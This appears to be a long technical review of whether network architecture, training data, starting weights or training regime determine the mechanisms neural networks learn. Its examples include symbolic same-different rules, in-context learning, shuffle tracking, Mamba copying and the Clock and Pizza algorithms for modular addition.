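*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proved that MLPs without an embedding table cannot learn certain abstract rules. For example, such an MLP can't learn to label AA and BB "same" and AB "different" in a way that carries over to symbols that never appeared in training. It has a separate input for each combination of symbol and position, so a C in the first position and a C in the second activate unrelated inputs.

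If C and D never appeared in training, only their random starting weights distinguish the inputs for C and D in the second position. Averaged over those starting weights, the network's output must therefore be the same for CC and CD, even though the correct labels differ. More training data about other symbols cannot help, because it does not remove this symmetry.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, showed that the proof fails once the MLP has a shared embedding table. The two halves of the input are then identical for CC and different for CD. Exchanging C and D everywhere turns CC into DD, which has the same label. They trained an MLP with four hidden layers on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was clearly better than chance when the set had more than about 512 symbols and nearly perfect beyond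 about 4,096.

Both architecture and data were decisive in this task. The network needed an embedding table to generalise, however much data it had, and once it had one, generalisation depended on the number of symbols. The MLP in Li and Webb's study is therefore not evidence that a network needs no helpful design features.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved a positive result for transformers, and diversity appears in it explicitly. They analysed a very wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final layer. With high probability, the error on an input $x$ that follows the pattern $z$ is at most

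$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}.$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the network's output, $f_*(z)$ is the correct label, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $\rho$. The quantity $\rho$ measures diversity and is large when no token fills the open places in a pattern much more often than the others. The bound approaches zero only if both $n$ and $\rho$ grow, so adding examples that use the same few tokens does not guarantee success.

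Based on the same analysis, Boix-Adserà and colleagues changed the architecture by adding one trainable number to each attention head. This made it easier for the head to detect that two tokens are identical, and the modified transformers needed about a tenth as much data to learn such tasks.

### Architectures built for relations

Taylor Webb, Li's co-author, had earlier helped develop the view that architecture should make abstract rules easier to learn. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks whose later stages receive only the relations between objects. For "cat dog cat", these stages receive the information that the first and third items match and the second differs. They receive the same information for "sun car sun", so a rule learned from one sequence carries over to the other.

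The *Abstractor*, which Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) presented in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, does this with a small change to attention. Ordinary attention and the Abstractor's version compute, respectively,

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(x_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j.$$

In both ordinary attention and the Abstractor, the weight $w_{ij}$ depends on a comparison between items $i$ and $j$. Ordinary attention passes on $v(x_j)$, which describes item $j$, while the Abstractor passes on $s_j$, a learned vector that in the simplest version depends only on the item's position. The symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B appear to do something similar, although their design does not force them to. Yang and colleagues took the idea for these heads from the Abstractor.

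The benefit of a suitable architecture is largest when training covers few objects. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced a recurrent network with an external memory that keeps roles separate from the objects that fill them. The 2023 review compares it with other designs, including a transformer and an LSTM, on rules such as ABA. Most of the networks did well when all 100 objects appeared in training, but only the one with the external memory generalised well when 95 of the objects were held back for the test.

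An architecture can also build in the wrong relation for a task. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on half of all possible pairs of 64 random objects to learn an order among them. The Abstractor learned the order. A relational network that compares objects symmetrically could not, because a comparison that gives the same result in both directions cannot represent "comes before". A plain MLP also failed.

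Tong and Pehlevan found a case in which the plain MLP was more flexible than an MLP restricted to relations. The restricted MLP efficiently learned to pick out the one point that lay away from a cluster of others. The plain MLP learned this task and also a version in which the other points lay along a line, which the restricted MLP failed to learn until the researchers gave it more layers.

These findings are compatible with Li and Webb's because the two lines of work used very different amounts of data. The relational networks did best with as few as five objects in training, while Li and Webb's modified transformers had 10,000 tokens. According to the 2023 review, general-purpose networks can learn abstract rules from enough data, but the right architecture reduces how much they need. Li and Webb's comparison at 10,000 tokens does not test this claim about architecture. Most of the relational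 experiments measured accuracy and did not intervene on the networks, so they provide less evidence about mechanisms.

### The earlier dispute over in-context learning

A similar disagreement had arisen over *in-context learning*, the ability to learn a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by one the network had to label. Each kind of character always had the same label in training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. The test used new characters with random labels, which a network could get right only by looking them up.

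Transformers learned to use the sequence when characters tended to recur within it and there were many rare kinds of character. Increasing the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 improved their performance. Recurrent networks with the same depth, width and number of weights never beat chance on this test, even after a thorough search for good training settings. Chan and colleagues concluded that architecture and data were both essential.

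Later work weakened the claim that in-context learning depends on architecture. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) compared thirteen architectures, including recurrent networks, and found that all of them could learn in context under some conditions, though they differed greatly in how efficiently they used examples. Tong and Pehlevan then showed that MLPs can also learn in context. As they made the training data more diverse, every architecture they tested switched from memorising to using the context. Transformers tended to switch at somewhat lower diversity than plain MLPs.

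The MLPs had one clear weakness. When the task was to infer a linear relationship from input-output pairs, a plain MLP stopped learning from the context once it contained more than 26 examples. The MLP-Mixer, a variant that alternately applies small MLPs across positions and across features, had no such difficulty. It also has no attention, so the lack of attention does not explain the plain MLP's failure.

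### Symbols in the data

Griffiths and colleagues argue more broadly that modern neural networks show rule-like behaviour because symbolic systems generated their training data, which include language, computer code and mathematics. They distinguish the abstract problem a system solves from the process it uses to solve it. A symbolic system such as grammar or logic may describe the problem well even if the process only approximates that symbolic system. Their argument also applies to the ABA task, since a rule produces every sequence.

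New architectures alone have not made networks generalise systematically, even when the training data follow rules perfectly. Training on many small, related tasks has helped more. For example, a network might have to learn a new visual category from a few images in each task. If shape defines the category in every task, the network should learn to categorise new objects by shape, and likewise for colour. The same architecture can therefore acquire different inductive biases depending on its training data.

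Griffiths and colleagues do accept that architecture plays some part. In a transformer, information at one position can determine which other position the network reads from, much as a computer program uses an address to find a value in memory. They also leave open whether networks carry out symbolic procedures internally or only approximate the results of such procedures.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested part of this question directly. They asked whether the vector in which a network stores a sequence has the form

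$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The vector $f_i$ stands for an item, such as a letter, and $r_i$ stands for its role, such as "second in the list". The product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the item to its role. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ convert the result to the network's coordinates.

The researchers fitted these quantities to a trained network, replaced the network's vector with the one from the equation, and let the network finish its task. Its behaviour changed little or not at all. The replacement worked for MLPs, recurrent networks and transformers that manipulated short sequences, and they found similar structure in seven large language models. The result supports Li and Webb's view that symbolic representations do not require a particular architecture. However, the equation describes the stored vector,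 not the steps that produce it, and recurrent networks and transformers differed in such steps when they counted.

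## Initial weights and training regime as causes

Experiments that compare architectures usually start every network from random weights and train it in a standard way. If another starting point or training procedure would change the mechanism a network learns, some of the apparent effect of architecture comes from these standard settings.

### Learning the starting weights

In *meta-learning*, a network trains on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Bencomo and colleagues used a method called Meta-SGD to find good starting weights in this way. Each task comes with a few labelled examples to learn from and some others for testing. The network begins with the starting weights $\theta$ and takes one step to reduce its error on the first set:

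$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{train}}$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, $\alpha$ contains a separate step size for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The method then measures the error of the new weights $\theta'$ on the task's test examples and adjusts $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to lower it. After thousands of rounds with different tasks but the same architecture, one step from $\theta$ is often enough to learn a similar task.

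The researchers applied this method to MLPs, LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across an image. They tried 16 combinations of depth and width for each architecture, kept the best, and repeated the process ten times. For comparison, they trained the same networks from random weights with a standard optimiser.

The networks learned three kinds of task. In concept learning, a network saw ten of 16 objects, labelled by a rule such as "red and small", and had to classify objects by that rule. In modular arithmetic, it had to predict remainders after division by an unknown $m$ from 20 noisy examples. Meta-training used odd values of $m$ and the test used even ones. In character recognition, it had to distinguish 20 handwritten characters from new alphabets after seeing five examples of each. The table shows results for image inputs. Networks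 with random initial weights trained for 200 steps, except in modular arithmetic, where they soon began to overfit and trained for only ten.

| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, learned start | Remainders, random start | Remainders, learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 77.5% | 93.5% | 35.1 | 0.98 | 28.5% | 75.3% |
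| CNN | 84.2% | 93.7% | 35.4 | 1.21 | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% | 12.6 | 0.87 | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% | 8.8 | 2.48 | 11.9% | 89.6% |

The figures for remainders are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The others are accuracies.

On concepts, the gap between the best and worst architecture shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 1.1. Scores near 100% leave less room for differences, but the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest also fell, from about 1.4 to 1.2. On remainders, the transformer had the lowest error with random starting weights and the highest with learned ones, so the ranking also depended on the starting weights.

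Character recognition gave a more mixed result. With learned starting weights, the transformer did better than a CNN that started from random weights, although CNNs are designed for images. The LSTM improved too, but only to 26%, and the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly.

Architecture also mattered more when the test tasks were unlike the training tasks. After meta-training only on ancient alphabets, the CNN still scored 89.8%, while the transformer fell to 55.4%, below the MLP's 60.1%. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it does not have to learn from the training tasks that a stroke looks the same in different places.

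Every architecture failed, with errors above 50, when meta-training used values of $m$ up to 20 and the test used values from 21 to 40. Learned starting weights could even increase the error. When the examples covered all 100 numbers, the MLP's error was 53.9 with learned starting weights and 31.1 with random ones. An LSTM produced curves like those for the values of $m$ used in meta-training, although these curves clearly did not match the examples.

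Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a network has to generalise far beyond its training tasks. However, their starting weights were learned from thousands of related tasks. The experiment therefore shows that different architectures can acquire similar inductive biases from the same experience, but not that random starting weights cause the differences seen in ordinary training. It also measured only performance, so an LSTM and a transformer with equal scores may have computed the answers differently.

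### Same-different judgements and how far features change

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, changed only the training method and kept the training images the same. Each image contained two shapes, and a CNN had to decide whether they were the same. The shapes came from ten sets, such as arrows and irregular polygons. With conventional training, CNNs with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly stayed at chance, even on new images of familiar kinds of shapes. With meta-learning, the six-layer CNN was almost perfect on all ten sets. When they left one set out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was around 95% for all but three of the sets.

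Gupta and colleagues' result makes it less likely that CNNs lack the inductive bias for abstract relations, as some researchers had suspected after earlier failures on this task. Architecture still mattered, because the two-layer CNN remained at chance on most sets even with meta-learning. The meta-trained networks also had an advantage at test time, since they could first adapt to between four and ten labelled examples.

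In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) changed how an MLP makes same-different judgements without using meta-learning. They varied how much training alters the network's hidden features, the quantities its hidden neurons compute from the input. In the *rich* regime, these features change substantially and adapt to the task. In the *lazy* regime, they stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the data through very small changes to many weights.

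Their MLP had one hidden layer and computed

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ joins two symbols, each a random vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors $w_i$ are the weights into the $m$ hidden neurons, $\phi$ is ReLU, and the $a_i$ are the output weights. A positive output means "same". The number $\gamma$ sets the regime. When $\gamma$ is tiny, a slight change in the weights changes the output a great deal, so the network can fit the data while its features hardly change. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the output, so the weights have to change more to have the same effect. The researchers used $\gamma = 1$ for the rich regime and $\gamma = 0.00001$ for the lazy one, and multiplied the learning rate by $\gamma^2$.

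To see what a good solution could look like, they built one by hand from four hidden neurons. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the sums of the numbers in the two symbols. Two of the neurons add the symbols together, and the other two subtract one from the other. Up to a constant factor, the output is

$$|s+s'| - \rho\,|s-s'|,$$

where $\rho$ is the relative strength of the second pair. If both sums are 3, the output is 6, which means "same". If the sums are 3 and 1 and $\rho$ is 3, the output is 4 − 6 = −2, which means "different". Two different symbols can have similar sums, so this small network makes mistakes. With $\rho = 3$, it recognises about 80% of different pairs. A larger $\rho$ raises this figure, and a wider network can compare the symbols in many other ways besides their sums.

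Networks in the rich regime developed the same structure. Each hidden neuron's weights for the second symbol became nearly equal to its weights for the first, or nearly the opposite. The researchers derived an approximate formula for such a network's accuracy on new symbols, which closely matched their simulations. The formula predicts about 91% accuracy after training on three symbols and 97% after five, however many numbers each symbol contains.

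In the lazy regime, this structure barely appeared. A lazy network can still use statistical differences between the two kinds of input. For example, the sum of all the input numbers varies more when both symbols are the same. But the lazy network often needed hundreds or thousands of training symbols, and the number grew with $d$, at worst in proportion to $d^2$. Tong and Pehlevan call the rich solution conceptual and the lazy one perceptual.

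The number of symbols a network needs to learn an abstract rule therefore depends on more than the architecture and the task. The same set of symbols can be diverse enough in one regime and far too small in the other, which complicates the results on data diversity.

The pattern also held for images of random dot patterns and pentominoes (shapes made of five squares). In earlier work by others, an MLP had failed on the pentomino task without a special curriculum. Tong and Pehlevan's MLP learned it without one in the rich regime. When the network had to judge whether two photographs belonged to the same category, richer training helped only up to a point. The richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the limited number of images.

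### The scale of a transformer's starting weights

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the size of the random starting weights can have a similar influence in transformers (*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*). Their task applies two operations to a number. *a* adds 5, *b* adds 1, *c* subtracts 2 and *d* subtracts 8, so the answer to "23 a b" is 29. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, leaving out "c d" and "d c".

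For a layer with $n$ inputs, the researchers drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/n^r$. With 100 inputs, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.025. At $r = 0.2$, the networks mostly memorised their training examples. At 0.5, they could apply the familiar pairs to new cases but failed on the two missing pairs. At 0.8, they solved the missing pairs as well. A stronger penalty on large weights during training had a similar effect to raising $r$.

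To examine the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues blocked information about the second operation in a two-layer transformer. If a network applies the operations one after the other, "23 a" and "27 b" should then lead to similar outputs, because the first operation gives 28 in both cases. The outputs were similar in networks with small starting weights but mostly dissimilar in those with larger ones, which suggests that the latter had learned each pair of operations as a unit. An initialization rate of 0.5 is also the default in PyTorch, a widely used software library, although PyTorch draws the weights from a uniform distribution. Researchers who kept this setting could have blamed the transformer architecture for the failure.

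### Two ways to track a shuffle

Training can also lead transformers to different solutions that both work. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers from two language model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, to follow three or five objects through 100 shuffles and give the arrangement after each one. They found two algorithms among the trained models.

Suppose that three objects start in the order A B C:

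| Shuffle | Resulting order | Type of shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two places | B A C | odd |
| 2. Swap the last two places | B C A | odd |
| 3. Move the first object to the end | C A B | even |
| 4. Swap the first two places | A C B | odd |

A shuffle is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. Moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so it is even.

The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring shuffles, as in the pairwise construction of Liu and colleagues. One layer combines shuffles 1 and 2 into "move the first object to the end", and shuffles 3 and 4 into "swap the first and last places". The next layer combines these two results. Moving A to the end gives B C A, and swapping the first and last places gives A C B. The network can combine shuffles 3 and 4 before computing where any object is, because their joint effect doesn't depend on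 the arrangement.

The *parity-associative algorithm* first checks whether the number of odd shuffles so far is odd or even. Here there are three odd shuffles, so the final order must be an odd number of swaps away from A B C, which leaves B A C, A C B and C B A. The network then has to work out which of them is correct.

It could do so by finding which object is last. After shuffles 1 and 2, A is last and the number of odd shuffles is even, so the order is B C A. Shuffles 3 and 4 move the first object to the end, so B is last. The only odd order with B last is A C B. Li and colleagues found that trained networks separated parity from a division of the six orders into three pairs. But the pairs differed between networks, and the researchers do not specify how the networks update which pair the current order belongs to.

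To tell the algorithms apart, they ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They then copied activity from one run into the other at a single layer, for every position up to a chosen point. In the deeper layers of both kinds of network, copying the early positions had no effect, because later positions had already taken up their information. The number of positions that could be copied without effect grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the network combines shuffles in pairs.

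In the parity-associative networks, some copies in the middle layers only partly restored the answer. The final position had already received the parity from the other run, so the network tended to give an order with the wrong parity. This effect disappeared when both sequences ended with the same parity. These networks also had attention heads in early layers that attended mainly to odd shuffles, while the associative networks had no such heads. Li and colleagues note that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a network follows it exactly.

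Associative networks usually generalised better to longer sequences than parity-associative networks did. Parity-associative networks still predicted parity accurately at lengths where their predictions of the full arrangement were no longer accurate.

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined whether a network learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Across many runs, architecture and pretraining on text also had clear effects, while model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the parity-associative algorithm from random weights and the associative one after pretraining. The effect of pretraining therefore depended on the architecture. The two families differ in how they encode position, whether attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, and whether input and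 output share an embedding table. The researchers did not test which of these differences matters.

A preliminary task could also influence which algorithm a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict only the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even if they were pretrained Pythia models. Randomly initialized networks that first learned to predict the next symbol in sequences with certain statistical regularities always learned the associative algorithm. Predicting random symbols first made no difference, and neither did starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them, which led to the associative algorithm in two of five GPT-2 runs.

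In these larger comparisons, the researchers classified each network after 10,000 training steps by how its accuracy declined with length. They did not repeat the full set of interventions, so the evidence for the proportions is weaker than the evidence for the two algorithms.

### Comparing packages

An experiment that compares a transformer with a state space model normally compares two combinations of architecture, weight initialisation rule, optimiser, learning rate range, depth and width. If the results differ, any of these could be responsible. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimiser should count as a source of inductive bias in much the same way as the architecture.

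Copying is a good example because Mamba had failed at it well before its state was full. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) changed only Mamba's starting weights. They set the factors that scale down the old state close to 1, so the network forgot very little at first. They also made the weights that write to the state similar to those that read from it, which makes it easier to find a stored item that resembles the current one. Within a few hundred steps, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those in training. Earlier experiments had used tens of thousands of steps.

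Mamba-2 with a state of size 32 and the new starting weights performed about as well as it did with a state of size 512 and the default weights. The new weights also made some layers combine earlier tokens in a pattern similar to that of an attention layer trained on the same task. The starting weights may therefore have changed the mechanism as well as the accuracy, although the researchers compared the patterns by eye and did not intervene on them. Even with these weights, Mamba could not copy strings far longer than those it had trained on.

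Okpekpe and Orvieto found on the same copying task that matching the number of weights does not make a comparison fair either. They compared three models with 150 million weights each. A 12-layer transformer copied perfectly, a 24-layer Mamba scored 16%, and a Mamba with 12 wider layers scored 100%. As in their recall experiments, Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range of learning rates.

Standard settings can put transformers at a disadvantage too. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tested networks on the Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs on which state space models had done much better. Trained from random weights, a transformer averaged 74.3% and the state space model S4 86.1%. The researchers then added a preliminary stage in which each network filled in missing parts of the task's own training inputs. This stage used no new data,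 but it raised the averages to 86.2% and 86.8%, nearly removing the gap.

The choice of which run to report can change a comparison. In Chang and Bisk's counting experiments, transformers with certain position encodings often did far better in the best of five runs than in the median run.

One reply to this objection is that people do train networks with default settings. Anyone who uses a standard Mamba gets its initial weights along with its layers, so the difference between such packages of layers and weights is real in practice. Learned initial weights like those of Bencomo and colleagues have to be produced deliberately, by training on many related tasks.

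Sensitivity to training settings can also be a property of the architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched learning rates equally finely for transformers and Mamba, and Mamba's workable range was still much narrower. Some differences remained after tuning. For example, a one-layer transformer still failed at recall when widened to as many as 2,048 numbers per token. No choice of starting weights can remove a proven limit on what an architecture can represent.

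The reply supports predictions about networks trained in the same way, but default training setups change over time and differ between settings. Small experiments usually start from random weights, while most language models in use are pretrained on large amounts of text. In Pythia, pretraining reversed which shuffling algorithm was more common. Trockman and colleagues found that some layers of a Mamba model pretrained on text had developed on their own much of the structure that the new starting weights provide. A package effect in small, randomly initialised networks may therefore disappear in pretrained ones.

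Attributing a mechanism to the architecture itself would require training each architecture many times, with several kinds of starting weights and a learning rate tuned for that architecture, and using interventions to identify the mechanism in each run. Existing studies cover parts of this design. Bencomo and colleagues varied both architecture and starting weights but measured only performance. Li and colleagues did identify mechanisms, but they compared only two families of transformers.

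## Modular addition and the claim of a universal algorithm

Architecture, data and starting weights can affect the mechanism only if the task allows more than one. According to the *universality* hypothesis, different networks trained on the same task learn the same features and circuits. The most closely studied test is modular addition, which wraps around after a fixed number $n$, as hours do on a clock. Researchers first found one algorithm in trained networks, then a second that seemed to depend on the architecture. Some researchers have since argued that the two are versions of the same algorithm.

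### Addition on a circle

The sum $(a+b) \bmod n$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$. If $n$ is 12, then 10 + 3 gives 1. One can compute this with angles by placing the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The method also works if the numbers go around the circle several times. At frequency 5, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, which puts 10 at 60 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. Their sum is 150 degrees, again the position of 1. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

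$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}.$$

In a typical experiment, a network trains on some of the $n^2$ possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Each number is presented as an arbitrary token, so the network has to learn the circular order from the training pairs.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for $n = 113$. It soon fitted its training data but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through them. Its embeddings placed the numbers on circles, mainly at five frequencies. The attention and MLP layers then combined the coordinates according to the rules for adding angles:

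$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

At each frequency, the network scored every possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 1, for example, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 in total, and an answer off by one scores about −2.

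A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The Pizza

The method that Nanda and colleagues found, later named the *Clock*, requires the network to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Attention can do this, because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, using $n = 59$. They concluded that the second network averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

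$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 lies on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the *Pizza*. It needs absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions and easy for ReLU neurons to compute.

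For a single frequency, the two algorithms give an answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are different. A Pizza network therefore needs other frequencies to handle such pairs. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly with one of its circles and 91.4% with three. The standard transformer reached 100% with three.

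Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* is the similarity between the effects of small changes to the two inputs, and it should be high for the Pizza algorithm. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the score of the correct answer depends strongly on $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33% and 0.85 for the standard transformer.

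They then trained many transformers whose attention weights were a mix of constant and learned. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the switch to the Clock happened at a higher share of learned attention. This seemed to be a clear case of architecture determining the algorithm.

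However, the comparison covers only part of what the networks learned. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces such curves, so some of these networks may have used the same waves in a less tidy arrangement.

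### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you solve a problem modulo 12 by solving it modulo 3 and modulo 4.

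For example, 10 + 9 is 7 modulo 12. Modulo 3, the two numbers are 1 and 0, so the answer has remainder 1 and must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Modulo 4, they are 2 and 1, so the answer has remainder 3 and must be 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is in both sets. A set of numbers with the same remainder is called a *coset*.

A cosine wave can distinguish a coset from the other numbers. At frequency 4 on a circle of 12, neighbouring numbers are 120 degrees apart, so the coset 0, 3, 6 and 9 falls on a single point. A neuron that computes the cosine of a number's angle is positive for those four numbers and negative for the other eight.

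If $n$ is 13, no frequency puts two different numbers at the same point on the circle, because 13 is prime. At frequency 4, the cosine is largest for 0, followed by 3 and 10, then 6 and 7, then 4 and 9. The neuron is positive for these seven numbers, which still lie roughly three apart. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the output layer adds up the evidence from all frequencies.

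They also proved that a network needs only on the order of $\log n$ frequencies. According to their formula, four random frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score will exceed every other answer's by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. For $n = 5{,}900$, eight are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

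The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers over a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. In MLPs, replacing the neurons in every layer with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$.

The resemblance to the theorem is loose. For $n = 66$, all the architectures preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, but a network often learned only one of these, alongside frequencies that do not produce exact cosets. The one exact frequency gives a single remainder, which is not enough to identify the answer. The networks also add graded scores, whereas the theorem intersects sets.

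The abstract algorithm also does not specify how a network computes its approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as different ways of implementing the algorithm. Their claim can therefore be true even if the architecture determines the more detailed steps.

Architecture also affected how many frequencies a network used. MLPs with one hidden layer and no embedding table learned all of them, but adding an embedding table or more layers reduced the number to a handful. The researchers do not know why.

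Chance helps determine which frequencies a network learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves comes to dominate.

Waves of this kind also occur in other architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found them in a recurrent network and showed, by changing the network's weights, that its accuracy depended on the waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as images, using the same trigonometric rules to combine periodic features.

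### Discs and tori

A team with several of the same members then questioned whether the Clock and Pizza networks differ even in their detailed steps. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input, before the ReLU, has approximately the form

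$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

They call this a *simple neuron*. The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the two waves and can differ from neuron to neuron. If the phases within each neuron are equal, so that $\phi_L = \phi_R = \phi$, the formula becomes

$$N(a,b) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

The neurons' inputs then depend on only two quantities, the sums in brackets, however many neurons there are. Plotted for all pairs, these quantities form the same disc as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases vary independently, the inputs depend on four quantities: $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. These describe one circle for $a$ and another for $b$, which together form a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. A group of simple neurons cannot produce the single circle for $a+b$ that the Clock algorithm would have at this point.

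The researchers examined four architectures for $n = 59$: the transformers with constant and learned attention, an MLP that adds the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ before its first layer, and an MLP that receives them side by side. They found that in each of the original Clock and Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc. The points also formed a disc in the MLP that adds its inputs. In the side-by-side MLP, four dimensions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and the points formed a torus.

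To test many networks, the team used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities of a shape. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 networks for each architecture with one, two and three layers and estimated these numbers from the activity for all 3,481 pairs. In the first layer, both transformers and the adding MLP mostly formed discs, while the side-by-side MLP formed tori. In later layers, all of them moved towards a circle for the answer. The method can mistake a ring with a small hole for a disc, and did so in some output layers.

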